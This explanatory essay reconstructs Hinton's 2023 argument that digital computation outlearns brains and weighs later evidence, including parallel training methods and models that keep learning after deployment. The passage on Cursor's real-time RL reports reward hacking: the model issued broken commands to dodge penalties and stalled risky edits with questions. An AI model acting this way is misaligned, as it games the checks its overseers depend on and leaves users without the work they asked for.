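# Geoffrey Hinton's "Two Paths to Intelligence" lecture, Cambridge, May 2023

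## What Hinton believed before 2023 and what changed his mind

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose work on neural networks, the technique behind systems such as ChatGPT, won him a share of the 2018 Turing Award and of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics. On 25 May 2023, a few weeks after leaving Google, he gave a public lecture in Cambridge called "Two Paths to Intelligence". The University of Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, Centre for the Study of Existential Risk and Department of Engineering organised it. His abstract, in the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's *Geoff Hinton Public Lecture* (2023), ends with the claim that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge and "may soon be much more intelligent than us".

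This was a reversal for Hinton. As late as December 2022, he was proposing that some of AI should move from digital computers to hardware more like the brain. His reasons for proposing this, and for then changing his mind, depend on how neural networks learn and what digital hardware does for them.

### Weights and backpropagation

A neural network consists of many simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable connection strengths, called weights, adds up the products and passes on a result. The weights store what the network has learned.

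In a May 2023 conference talk, transcribed in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, Hinton used the example of a network that detects birds. A colour image of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, which the network has to turn into a yes or a no. One layer might respond to edges, the next to pairs of edges that meet at a sharp angle (possibly a beak) or to rings of edges (possibly an eye), and a third to a beak and an eye in the right positions. Setting all the network's weights by hand would be more or less impossible, so training starts from random weights. If the output for a picture of a bird is, say, 0.5, training works out how to change every weight so that the output becomes 0.501, and repeats this a great many times.

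Backpropagation is the procedure that works out the changes. For example, a network with two weights might receive an input of 2. The first weight, 0.5, turns it into an activity of 1 in a middle unit, and the second weight, 0.8, turns that into an output of 0.8. The right answer is 1, so the output is 0.2 too low. A small increase in the second weight raises the output by the same amount, because the middle unit's activity is 1. A small increase in the first weight raises the output by 1.6 times the increase, because the change is multiplied by the input of 2 and then by the second weight of 0.8. Multiplying the shortfall by these sensitivities gives 0.2 and 0.32, and a step size of 0.1 scales them down to 0.02 and 0.032. The second weight becomes 0.82 and the first becomes 0.532, which raises the output to about 0.87.

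The calculation for the first weight reuses a number from the layer above it, so one sweep from output back to input is enough for every weight in the network. Nudging each weight separately would take one run of the network per weight.

Several groups discovered backpropagation independently. In a 1986 paper in *Nature*, Hinton, David Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed that it could build useful internal representations, but said it was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Hinton never came to like it. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, a *New Yorker* profile, quotes him calling it "so unsatisfying intellectually" and adding that, unfortunately, it just works better.

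### Digital and analog computation

In the example above, the correction to the first weight depended on knowing that the second weight was exactly 0.8. A digital computer meets that condition easily because it stores 0.8 as a string of bits, and the same program gives the same result on any suitable machine. This requires energy and precise manufacturing, since every transistor has to be reliably on or off.

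Analog computers do arithmetic through the physics of their circuits. If a voltage stands for a unit's activity and a component's conductance stands for a weight, the current through the component is their product, and currents that meet on a wire add up. This takes very little power, but no two devices are identical. A conductance meant to be 0.8 may be 0.78 on one chip and 0.83 on the next. A network can learn to work well with the quirks of its own chip, but its weights will then be wrong for any other. Backpropagation is also difficult, because a backward pass that assumes the design values will compute the wrong corrections. In a December 2022 interview with Radical Ventures, an investment firm in which he has a stake, Hinton said that backpropagation needs a perfect model of the forward pass, and so it "can't run on low-wattage analog hardware".

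The brain is analog in this sense, and for decades Hinton took the brain as the standard to aim at.

### The view he held for most of his career

Hinton's contrast between brains and computers goes back to his student days in Cambridge when, according to Rothman, the philosopher Bernard Williams pointed out to him that different thoughts must reflect different physical arrangements in the brain, whereas a computer's software is independent of its hardware. In 2024, Hinton said that for half a century he had expected that making neural networks more like the brain would improve them.

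An interview from April 2022, GV's *Geoffrey Hinton on the Exploration of Thought* (2022), is better evidence than a later recollection like that, which is easy to tidy up. Hinton agreed there that he cared much more about how the brain works than about getting computers to classify things, and he saw good learning algorithms as a welcome side effect. Asked what AI still lacked, he said that the brain's synapses adapt at many different speeds. He wanted networks to have "fast weights", a rapidly fading layer on top of the long-term weights that would serve as short-term memory. Digital hardware made this difficult because fetching weights from memory is slow, so a machine has to apply the same weights to a whole batch of examples at once, and fast weights would differ from example to example.

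In the same interview, Hinton said that deep learning had hit no roadblocks and that networks still improved as they grew. He believed that digital networks were good and that more brain-like networks, on more brain-like hardware, would be better.

### The forward-forward algorithm

Hardware of that kind needed a learning method that did not depend on knowing the hardware's details. Hinton offered one in December 2022 in a paper, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm: Some Preliminary Investigations*, and in a talk at NeurIPS, the main machine-learning conference. In the talk's abstract, *The Forward-Forward Algorithm for Training Deep Neural Networks*, Hinton (2022) said the method works on streaming data without interrupting it and would be much easier to implement in cortex than backpropagation. In a passage of the paper quoted in TechTalks' *What is the "forward-forward" algorithm, Geoffrey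 Hinton's new AI technique?* (2022), he argued against backpropagation as a theory of the brain, saying there is no convincing evidence that cortex sends error signals backwards or stores its activity for a later backward pass.

Forward-forward replaces the forward and backward passes of backpropagation with two forward passes, a positive one on real data and a negative one on false data. *The Forward-Forward Algorithm* (2025) describes a set-up for handwritten digits in which the label is part of the image, with each of the first ten pixels standing for one digit. A picture of a 7 is real data if the pixel for "7" is switched on, and false data if the pixel for "3" is switched on instead.

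Each layer has its own objective, which Hinton calls goodness. In the main version goodness is the sum of the squares of the activities in the layer. Training changes the layer's weights so that goodness rises above a threshold for real data and falls below it for false data. If G is the goodness and θ the threshold, the layer's estimate that its input is real is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(G − θ)).

A layer with activities 1, 2 and 0 has a goodness of 5. With a threshold of 4, the estimated probability that the input is real is about 0.73. The weights then change to raise that estimate if the input was real, or lower it if the input was false. Learning doesn't require anything to be sent back from the layers above, so it still works if the signal passes through a component whose behaviour is unknown.

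The algorithm scales each layer's activities to a standard length before passing them to the next layer. Otherwise the next layer could separate real data from false by the size of the signal alone, without learning anything new. To classify a new digit, one can run the network with each of the ten labels in turn and pick the label that produces the most goodness.

Hinton had already explored learning from false data in the early 1980s, when he and Terrence Sejnowski built the Boltzmann machine. This network alternated between a "waking" phase, in which it fitted its features to real examples, and a "sleeping" phase, in which it generated its own examples and weakened the features behind them. He told Radical Ventures that the negative passes in forward-forward could also happen offline, during something like sleep.

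On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, the Forward-Forward algorithm had an error rate of 1.36 per cent after 60 passes through the training data, according to TechTalks, which says backpropagation needed 20 passes for a similar result. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* (2023) puts the backpropagation error rate at 1.4 per cent. By these figures, Forward-Forward was about as accurate as backpropagation but learned more slowly. Hinton regarded MNIST as a minimum test. In the GV interview he called it the Drosophila of machine learning and said one should be very suspicious of a learning algorithm that fails on it.

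Backpropagation did better on CIFAR-10, a harder dataset of small colour photographs in ten categories. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* (2026) reports that Hinton's error rates were 41 to 46 per cent for forward-forward and 37 to 39 per cent for backpropagation on comparable networks. Both are high by the standards of the field because he deliberately used simple networks.

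Attempts to repeat the results had mixed success. *Extending the Forward Forward Algorithm* reports an error rate of 1.37 per cent on MNIST. Reproducing the work was difficult because the original paper left out settings such as the threshold and the learning rate, and raising the threshold from 0.5 to 10 made a large difference. The reproduction in *The Cascaded Forward Algorithm for Neural Network Training* (2023) had error rates of 2.02 per cent on MNIST and 46.03 per cent on CIFAR-10. Later variants do better. *Cumulative-Goodness Free-Riding in Forward-Forward Networks* reports that a network with 107 million weights reached about 91 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with Hinton's best of 59 per cent. Backpropagation had reached that level by the mid-2010s.

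Hinton wrote that the method generalised somewhat less well than backpropagation on several of his toy problems and was unlikely to replace it where power was no concern. He saw two uses for the method, as a model of learning in cortex and as a way of using very low-power analog hardware.

### Mortal computation

The paper introduces mortal computation when discussing the low-power use, but Hinton had described the idea eight months earlier in the GV interview, where he predicted two kinds of computer. The computers we have now are immortal, because if the hardware dies, the program or the weights can run on another machine. Mortal computers would be grown rather than manufactured, each a little different, like the root balls of plants in identical pots. Each would learn to use its own hardware, and what it had learned would die with it, except for whatever a younger computer could pick up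 by imitating it. His example was a toaster that could discuss your toast with you, using a chip that cost two dollars, ran on a few watts and had something like the abilities of GPT-3.

In the December paper, Hinton argued on engineering grounds. Keeping software separate from hardware makes copying possible, but he thought that giving up this separation could save a great deal of energy and make chips much cheaper to produce. For a network with a trillion weights that ran on a few watts, he wrote, mortal computation "may be the only option". He recognized the drawback that each such computer would have to be trained separately. In the Radical Ventures interview, he compared a billion of them to a billion toddlers.

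The neurobiologist Peter Robin Hiesinger objected to this picture in TechTalks. He argued that a general learning procedure running on hardware whose details are unknown is still software separate from hardware, and Hinton wanted to abandon that separation. In a real brain, Hiesinger said, genes put a great deal of information into the wiring before learning from experience begins. If he is right, forward-forward would be at best one part of what makes brains efficient.

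### The change of early 2023

Hinton changed his mind as he continued to work on the hardware problem. He explained this most clearly in an interview with the journalist Nicholas Thompson on 31 May 2024, recorded in an automatic transcript, Digital Watch's *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)* (2024). He had been trying to work out how analog computers could run large language models on 30 watts instead of megawatts. While doing so, he became convinced that digital computation has an advantage the brain can never have, because many identical copies of a model can each learn from different data and pool what they learn. He dates this change to the beginning of 2023.

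Rothman's November 2023 profile gives a similar account. The chips Hinton had in mind would learn by varying their conductances, so nobody could copy the weights from one to another, and each machine "would have to go to school". The prospect of such chips still excited Hinton, but he had come to think, with regret, that digital intelligence might be more powerful.

Oddly, Hinton already knew that digital weights could be copied. He had said so in April 2022, when he described immortality as a great convenience for banking. No new fact about computers seems to have come to light in between. Instead, he had apparently started to see copying as an advantage in learning, rather than mainly as a safeguard against hardware failure. Others had come close to the same idea. When the pseudonymous writer the gears to ascension posted Hinton's talk on mortal hardware to the forum LessWrong (*Hinton*,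 2023), a commenter asked whether the ability to duplicate a model wouldn't outweigh any savings from analog hardware.

At the time, Hinton emphasized the performance of GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, as the evidence that had changed his mind. Fortune (2023) quotes him as telling MIT Technology Review, "I have suddenly switched my views". In his talk at that magazine's EmTech Digital conference on 3 May 2023, he said that he had changed his mind completely over the previous few months. He estimated that models like GPT-4 had about a trillion connections, against 100 trillion in a human brain, yet held perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge as any one person. These figures are rough, and OpenAI had not published the size of GPT-4. Hinton inferred from them that backpropagation might be a much better learning algorithm than whatever the brain uses. He then turned to copying, as "a separate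 piece of the argument".

GPT-4's reasoning had also surprised him. He had told it that some rooms in his house were white, some blue and some yellow, that yellow paint fades to white within a year, and that he wanted every room white in two years. The model answered that he should paint the blue rooms yellow.

The two accounts fit together reasonably well. The analog project cannot be a later embellishment, because the abstract of the Cambridge lecture, from the same month as the EmTech talk, starts from low-power analog hardware and concludes that digital computation is superior. The dates fit less well, because OpenAI released GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, which is late for something that changed his mind at the beginning of the year. Perhaps GPT-4 confirmed a view he was already forming, or perhaps he gave only a rough date.

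Hinton told Thompson in 2024 that around March 2023 he began talking to people who were frightened of AI as a threat to human existence, including Roger Grosse, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Toronto. He said they encouraged him to go public, but he credits his technical conclusion to the work on analog computers.

### Leaving Google

Hinton had worked half-time at Google for ten years when he left at the end of April 2023. Press reports tended to present his departure as a resignation in protest, or close to it. Fortune wrote that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns" about unchecked AI development.

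Hinton's own explanations for leaving Google are more ordinary. At EmTech, two days after the news broke, he first said that he was 75, his memory was not as good as it had been, and he forgot to do things when he programmed, "so it was time to retire". His second reason was that he had changed his mind about brains and digital intelligence. A year later he told Thompson that he would have retired at that age anyway, and that he also wanted to speak freely about the dangers. He told an interviewer from the University of Edinburgh (2024), where he had been a graduate student, that he left "because I was old" and used the opportunity to warn people. He had no grievance against the company. He said at EmTech that Google had been careful with its language models for years, and that it had little choice about releasing them once Microsoft put OpenAI's on the market.

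## The lecture's case that digital intelligence learns better than brains

The organisers advertised the lecture as a talk about the risks of AI (Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, *Two Paths to Intelligence*, 2023), but Hinton's abstract is almost entirely about hardware and learning. He starts with why computers keep software separate from hardware, then asks what a learning machine could gain by giving up that separation, how it would learn, and how it could pass on what it knew. Next he discusses digital copies that pool their learning. The lecture also covered AI systems that might seek control and whether a chatbot can have subjective experience.

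The technical argument, as Hinton set it out in the abstract that the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk published, has five premises:

1. Digital computers can run exactly the same computation on different pieces of hardware, but they need a lot of energy and precise manufacturing.
2. A computer that learns could save energy by using the analog quirks of its own hardware. Its knowledge would then die with that hardware.
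3. Such a computer can pass on its knowledge only if a younger one imitates its outputs, which is slow.
4. Identical digital copies can learn from different data and share the results quickly by averaging their weight changes.
5. Digital computers can use backpropagation, which scales much better than any learning procedure yet found for analog hardware.

Hinton concludes that large-scale digital computation is probably far better than biological computation at acquiring knowledge, and may soon be much more intelligent than people.

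Premises 2, 3 and 5 are about analog machines, but the conclusion is about brains. Hinton therefore also needs to assume that the brain has no learning procedure good enough to make up for its inability to copy weights. Nobody knows how the brain learns, so he could only support this indirectly, by pointing to how much GPT-4 knew for its size.

### The energy saving and what it costs

Most of the work in running a neural network is multiplying activities by weights. A digital circuit does this much like long multiplication, combining every bit of one number with every bit of the other, then shifting and adding the results. Multiplying 5 by 3, which is 101 times 011 in three-bit binary, takes nine one-bit products. Two n-bit numbers need about n² one-bit products, so two 32-bit numbers need 1,024. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so one pass through it at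 32 bits takes about a billion one-bit products, plus the additions.

An analog circuit computes each product in a single physical step. A voltage of 0.2 volts across a conductance of 3 microsiemens drives a current of 0.6 microamps. If 0.1 volts across 5 microsiemens adds another 0.5 microamps to the same wire, the wire carries 1.1 microamps, which is the weighted sum required by the network.

Stellar Moments, a website that summarises talks, gives a figure of roughly 256 times fewer bit operations per multiplication in its account of another Hinton lecture, which is n² for 16-bit numbers. The saving in energy could be quite different from the saving in operations. Many AI chips now work with 8 bits or fewer, which reduces the figure to 64 or less. But digital chips also use a lot of their energy fetching weights from memory, which an analog chip avoids because each weight sits where the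 multiplication happens. Analog chips usually have to convert their results back into digital form, though, which also takes energy.

Analog hardware saves energy by tolerating imprecise components, which is also why its learned knowledge can't be copied to another device. Weights that make up for one chip's faults produce the wrong sums on another, and the errors can build up from layer to layer. Engineers could measure every component and correct for each one, but that would require the precision the design was meant to avoid.

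Hinton thinks the same is true of brains. In his interview with Radical Ventures, he dismissed uploading oneself to a computer as nonsense. A brain's weights depend for their meaning on where its connections run and how each neuron responds, so one person's weights would be useless in another person's head. A working copy would also have to reproduce the time delays between neurons, the effects of each neuron's recent activity and the chemicals in its local blood supply.

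### Learning without a model of the hardware

In the abstract, Hinton promises to briefly describe one algorithm that can learn on such a device without a good model of the device, but he doesn't name the algorithm. By then he had worked on two that fit, forward-forward and perturbation learning. Perturbation learning is a much older idea that he and his colleagues had recently tried to scale up.

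In its simplest form, perturbation learning changes one weight slightly, runs the network again and keeps the change if the error falls. This works on any hardware, because it only requires measuring the result. But it is too slow for large networks, because testing each weight once in a layer with a million weights takes a million runs.

The obvious shortcut is to change all the weights at once, at random, and see what happens to the error. Over many tries, a weight whose increases tend to go with a lower error should go up. The difficulty is noise. Let g₁, g₂ and so on be the true sensitivities of the error to each of N weights, and let ε₁, ε₂ and so on be the random changes, each of them plus or minus a small amount s. The error changes by about

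ΔE = g₁ε₁ + g₂ε₂ + … + g_Nε_N.

Multiplying ΔE by ε₁ and dividing by s² gives an estimate of g₁. The first term equals g₁ exactly, but each of the others adds or subtracts its own sensitivity at random. If the sensitivities are all about the same size, this noise is roughly √N times as large as g₁. For a million weights, the noise is about 1,000 times as large, and averaging it down to the size of g₁ takes about a million tries, so the shortcut of changing all the weights at once saves almost no work.

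Perturbing activities works better because, for any one training example, the million weights affect the error only through the total input to each of the layer's 1,000 output units. If one perturbs those 1,000 totals instead, the noise is only about 32 times the signal, and about 1,000 tries are enough to reduce it to the signal's size. Each weight's correction can then be calculated from information available at that connection. For example, if the error falls by 0.3 for each unit of extra input to an output unit, and one of the units feeding it has an activity of 2, then raising the weight between them lowers the error by 0.6 times the increase.

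A thousand tries is still a lot, and larger networks need more. In *The Forward-Forward Algorithm*, Hinton wrote that the learning rate has to shrink in proportion to the number of perturbed variables, so methods of this kind can't compete with backpropagation in networks with millions or billions of weights. In a footnote, he suggested avoiding this problem by dividing the network into small groups and giving each group its own objective. A bigger network would then have more groups of the same size, so the noise within each group wouldn't increase.

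Hinton and three co-authors had tried this in October 2022. They proved that perturbing activities gives less noisy estimates than perturbing weights, and they built a network with many local objectives, each involving only a few weights. The network matched backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs, it clearly beat earlier methods that avoid backpropagation but did not match backpropagation. These experiments ran on digital computers, which can calculate the effect of a perturbation exactly. Nobody had yet shown that the method would work on a large analog circuit whose behaviour was unknown.

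Another option is to use random weights in the backward pass of backpropagation, which removes the need to know the forward weights. Hinton noted in the forward-forward paper that this works surprisingly well on small tasks such as MNIST but scales badly.

So premise 5 was a fair description of the research in 2023, but it is weaker as evidence about brains. The brain learns with far more connections than any of these experimental networks have, so some learning procedure must work at that scale on biological hardware, even if nobody has found it.

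### Distillation

An analog computer that is wearing out can't transfer its weights to a newer one, so the newer one has to learn to copy the old one's behaviour. Hinton and two colleagues at Google named this technique distillation in 2015, when they used it to train small networks to imitate large ones.

Suppose a trained network, the teacher, assigns these probabilities to a photograph of a husky: husky 0.70, wolf 0.25, fox 0.049, teapot 0.001. An untrained student gives husky 0.40 and each of the others 0.20. The standard training method pushes each of the student's answers by the target minus the student's probability.

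| Answer | Student's probability | Push from the label "husky" alone | Push from the teacher's probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husky | 0.40 | +0.60 | +0.30 |
| Wolf | 0.20 | −0.20 | +0.05 |
| Fox | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.151 |
| Teapot | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.199 |

Training on only the label "husky" lowers the student's probability for "wolf" as much as for "teapot". The teacher's probabilities instead raise the probability of "wolf" slightly, so the student learns something from a single photograph about what huskies look like as well as what this animal is called.

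Even so, the student sees only the teacher's outputs, one example at a time, and has to find weights that reproduce them. People learning from speech get even less information, since a speaker says one word without giving the probabilities of the alternatives. TeamDay's *Geoffrey Hinton*, a summary of another of his talks, reports that he described human teaching as one person producing words and another learning by predicting them. Language models also learn from human writing by predicting the next word, so they get similarly limited information from each word.

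### Weight sharing

Digital models can learn much more through that channel because many copies can train at the same time. For example, two copies of a model might both have the weights 0.50 and 0.80. Training on a chemistry text calls for changes of +0.04 and −0.02 in one copy, while training on a law text calls for changes of 0 and +0.06 in the other. The average change is +0.02 for each weight, so both copies move to 0.52 and 0.82. The copies are identical again, and each has learned something from the text that only the other was trained on.

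Averaging the copies' weight changes only makes sense if the copies start out identical, because each weight has to do the same job in every copy. If two identical copies read different texts and average their changes after every step, the result in ordinary training is exactly the change that one copy would have made after reading both. A thousand copies can therefore get through a thousand batches of text in roughly the time that one copy needs for one batch, though the model still has to see just as many examples.

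By late 2023 Hinton was putting more weight on this point. In *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, a revised version of the Cambridge abstract, he describes thousands of identical agents looking at thousands of different datasets, and says this is why GPT-4 and Google's Gemini can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

Researchers also use the term "weight sharing" more broadly. In *Can the brain do weight-sharing?*, the abstract of a 2023 workshop talk, Hinton lists several kinds, including networks that apply the same weights to different parts of an image. He also counts backpropagation, because the backward pass uses the same weights as the forward pass. On this view, both digital advantages in the Cambridge argument come from being able to use exactly the same weights in more than one place.

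In the Cambridge abstract, Hinton wrote that the copies share what they learn "very efficiently", but he put no number on their advantage over talking. The well-known figures come from other occasions. TeamDay's summary and Stellar Moments' summary of a later lecture both give about 100 bits for a sentence, which is reasonable, since English carries roughly one bit per letter after allowing for its predictability. In an interview with the journalist Alex Kantrowitz, excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton said that copies with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits when they average their changes, or ten billion times as much as a sentence. The Stellar Moments summary uses a billion bits instead, which makes the ratio ten million.

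Neither ratio measures how much faster a digital model learns. The 100 bits are only the unpredictable part of a sentence, whereas the trillion bits are the full size of the message. Engineers can compress weight changes heavily without much harm to training, so much of that message must be redundant. But even if only a thousandth of it were useful, the copies would still exchange ten million times as much as a sentence carries, so Hinton's basic point holds.

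### Connections and knowledge

Copying explains how a digital model can take in so much text. Hinton also believed that backpropagation was better than the brain at packing knowledge into connections. He relied on a comparison he had made at EmTech three weeks before the lecture, where he said that GPT-4 had about a trillion connections to the brain's 100 trillion, but perhaps a thousand times as much knowledge. *Nobel Prize Winner Geoffrey Hinton Explores Two Paths to Intelligence*, an unsigned summary of the Cambridge lecture, also gives the thousandfold figure. Hinton repeated the connection counts on CBS's *60 Minutes*. In the exchange quoted by Digital Scholarship, he concluded that a chatbot has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections".

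If the numbers are right, GPT-4 stored 100,000 times as much knowledge per connection as a person does. All three numbers are assumptions, some weaker than others. The figure of a trillion connections for GPT-4 was a guess, and the figure for the brain is a common estimate that could be several times too low. The thousandfold advantage in knowledge wasn't measured, and it is hard to see how it could be, since most of what people know (how to tie a shoe, what a friend's voice sounds like) never appears in a general-knowledge test. Hinton has since applied the same argument to GPT-5, which, according to the Stellar Moments summary, has about 1 per cent as many connections as a brain and knows thousands of times more.

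The inference can hold even if these figures are far off. If GPT-4 knew only ten times as much as a person, it would still hold 1,000 times as much per connection. A more serious problem is that brains and language models get very different amounts of data. Seventy years is about 2.2 billion seconds, so a brain with 100 trillion connections has some 45,000 connections for every second of its life. Language models of GPT-4's generation learned from trillions of words, which is at least a few words per connection. A model with few connections and a vast amount of text has to pack its knowledge tightly, while a brain with connections to spare and little experience doesn't need to, and would do better to learn as much as possible from each experience. The comparison supports Hinton's claim that backpropagation is very good at compressing knowledge, but it doesn't show that backpropagation would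 learn more than the brain from the same experience.

### Subjective experience

Hinton also argued that a chatbot could have subjective experience. The details for Cambridge come from the unsigned summary, but they fit with what he said elsewhere that year. In *Two Paths to Intelligence* (Hinton, 2023), the abstract of a July keynote with the same title as the lecture but different content, he said he would end by asking whether language models that also process images could have subjective experience. He also ended an October talk in Toronto with the claim. His reason, according to the University of Toronto's *Geoffrey Hinton fields questions from scholars, students during academic talk*, was that most accounts of subjective experience are mistaken.

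In Hinton's view, someone who reports a subjective experience of pink elephants is describing a fault in their perception by saying what would have to be in the world for that perception to be correct. The elephants are hypothetical, and if they existed they would be ordinary elephants apart from their colour. He rejects the idea of an inner theatre, where a person who hallucinates pink elephants is watching elephants made of some special mental stuff.

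He then applies this to a chatbot with a camera. Someone puts a prism in front of the lens without telling the chatbot, and it gets the position of an object wrong. When it is told about the prism, it could say that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton holds that the chatbot would be using "subjective experience" exactly as people do. If having a subjective experience requires nothing more than a report like that, the chatbot has had one.

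The argument depends on that "if". Hinton gives a plausible account of what people tell each other when their senses mislead them. The account fits pain less well, because someone with a headache doesn't seem to be describing how the world would have to be for their perception to be correct. A critic can accept that the chatbot used the words properly and still ask whether it felt anything.

Two researchers have used Hinton's idea of mortal computation to question his conclusion. Johannes Kleiner, who works on mathematical theories of consciousness, argued in 2024 that if consciousness is a computation, it must be a mortal one. Digital chatbots run immortal computations, so on this view they could not be conscious, however well they described their mistakes. The neuroscientist Anil Seth is more tentative. He argues that a brain's computation can't be cleanly separated from the living material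 that carries it out, and he takes this as one reason to doubt that a digital machine would be conscious.

Hinton can't easily dismiss the distinction between digital and analog hardware, because his Cambridge argument depends on it. He can reply that the difference may matter a great deal for copying knowledge but not at all for experience. His story about the chatbot and the prism would be the same if the chatbot ran on an analog chip.

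## Objections to the case, and the evidence since 2023

Ferenc Huszár, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Cambridge, heard Hinton that week and replied in a blog post, *Mortal Komputation*, on 30 May 2023. He reported that some of his colleagues were reconsidering the direction of their research, but he doubted two steps of Hinton's argument. He thought that the benefit of copying a learner is limited by how much each copy learns, and that failing to find a rival to backpropagation doesn't show that none exists. Later evidence bears on both objections and on Hinton's claim that GPT-4 knew perhaps a thousand times as much as a person.

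### Pooling what copies learn

Huszár pointed out that training 10,000 copies of a network in parallel gains little if each copy learns little from each example. A person can learn a rule from one sentence. For example, a card player who is told that aces are now low will play the next hand correctly. One training step on the same sentence would mostly make a network slightly more likely to produce that sentence.

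Hinton had a partial answer. At the start of May he had told MIT Technology Review that a trained language model picks up new tasks from very few examples. This is true, and a model will also follow a new card rule if someone puts it in the prompt. But the model then learns the rule in its context, the text it is currently working from, and its weights don't change, so averaging weight changes can't pass what it learned to other copies.

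When copies of a model do store what they learn in their weights, pooling it works better than Hinton's argument required. Ordinary training keeps the copies identical by averaging after every step. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, lets them drift apart while each trains alone on its own share of the text, typically for dozens of steps. The system then averages the copies' changes since the last shared version, adds some momentum from earlier rounds and restarts every copy from the result.

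Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025), in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, tested how well the method works as models grow. They tuned it on models of 35 million to 2.4 billion weights, used the trends to choose settings for models of 4 billion and 10 billion, and trained those as a check. The copies averaged their movements every 30 steps. The total amount of text was the same however many copies shared it. The table compares the method's prediction error on unseen text with that of ordinary training.

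| Copies | 35 million weights | 2.4 billion weights | 10 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | +0.7% | −0.1% | −0.19% |
| 4 | +2.0% | +0.3% | +0.29% |
| 8 | +3.9% | +1.1% | – |

Letting the copies drift apart between synchronisations does less harm as models get larger. Training with two copies gave a slight gain, but this probably came from the momentum step rather than the pooling, since a single copy with the same step did equally well at 10 billion weights. The method cut total communication more than 100-fold. In a simulation of a 10-billion-weight model, ordinary training needed a link of about 105 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing half the time, while copies that synchronised every 100 steps needed 1.4 gigabits per second.

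Most early tests of DiLoCo measured only prediction error. Acker, Becker and colleagues (2025), in *What happens when nanochat meets DiLoCo?*, noted that researchers had hardly explored how such models perform after fine-tuning. Google's Decoupled DiLoCo Team (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*, found no harm to later training. The team let copies of a model send in their changes without waiting for one another. Models trained this way with eight copies matched ordinarily trained ones on text and image tests at 2, 5 and 9 billion weights. With simulated failures across 1.2 million chips, the system spent 88 per cent of its time on useful work, against 58 per cent for ordinary training. It also worked with copies on two generations of chip, a difference in hardware that copies on analog devices could not tolerate, even though the slowest ran 18 per cent behind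 the fastest.

None of this answers Huszár's objection, though, because the model still needs just as much training text. The model with 10 billion weights needs 200 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Learning after deployment

Hinton's picture of thousands of agents that each learn something different and share it suggests models that keep learning after deployment. In 2026 most models still didn't do this by updating their weights. *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026) reports that production assistants overwhelmingly keep their weights frozen and rely on memory held in context. *Learning on the Job* (2026) gives three reasons: updating weights requires training infrastructure, it can make a model forget what it learned earlier, and every new version needs a fresh round of evaluation and safety checks.

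Context is limited in size, so coding assistants commonly summarise old material to make room for new, and then summarise the summaries. In the experiments of *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, only 36.8 per cent of the knowledge survived three rounds of this, compared with 80.4 per cent when training wrote it into the weights.

However, *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues, 2026) compared learning in context with learning through weight updates, and found that context produced most of a model's improvement at a job. A model with 9 billion weights was given a stream of 109 related tasks in four settings, such as fixing bugs in one software project or repairing queries to one database. The model attempted each task before it could learn anything from it, so a better score had to come from earlier tasks. Without any learning it succeeded 28.8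 per cent of the time. Keeping records of its earlier attempts in context raised this to 49.4 per cent, and adding weight updates by reinforcement learning raised it to 51.6 per cent. The weight updates also partly restored the habit of checking the current task, which the model often skipped when it had only the records. The study trained a small set of added weights on a fairly small model, so larger updates might contribute more.

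The clearest exception to frozen weights comes from Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Its post *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a model that learns from its users as often as every five hours. Daily Dose of DS, a tutorial site, dates the post to March 2026. Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the model, turns their reactions into rewards, adjusts all the weights, tests the new version and releases it to everyone. For an earlier autocomplete model, Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version and collect the data for the next step.

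Cursor pools the data and trains centrally instead of having copies average their weights, but a lesson from one user's session can still change the model for all users, as Hinton described. So far the gains are modest. In a test on live users, the model's edits were 2.28 per cent more likely to stay in the code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent. The model also learned some bad lessons. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so the model learned to avoid a penalty by issuing broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to put off risky edits by asking questions. A system that shares lessons quickly will also spread bad ones unless someone catches them first, as Cursor's engineers did.

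### Alternatives to backpropagation

Huszár's other objection concerns premise 5, that backpropagation scales much better than any procedure yet found for analog hardware. The brain may use a procedure that researchers have missed. It may even use a version of backpropagation, in which case the digital advantage would have to come mainly from copying.

Hinton himself had argued that the brain may approximate backpropagation. In *Backpropagation and the brain* (2020), he, Timothy Lillicrap and three co-authors proposed that feedback connections in the cortex nudge neurons towards better activities, and that each connection learns from the difference the nudge makes. This would not need a separate backward pass. Part of the background was *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning* (2016), in which Lillicrap, Cownden and colleagues introduced a method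 that uses random weights in the backward pass. They did so because exact backpropagation needs symmetric connections that most neuroscientists think impossible in the brain. The method works because the forward weights gradually align with the random ones.

By December 2022 Hinton had turned against backpropagation as a theory of the cortex, but research on the idea continued. Max, Jaras and colleagues (2026), in *‘Backpropagation and the brain’ realized in cortical error neuron microcircuits*, built a computer model of several cortical areas in which some neurons represent the input, others compute errors, and together they carry out backpropagation. The model takes account of recent physiological findings, which makes the idea more plausible, but it can't show that real cortex works this way. The 2019 review *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain* called that an open question,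 and it remains open.

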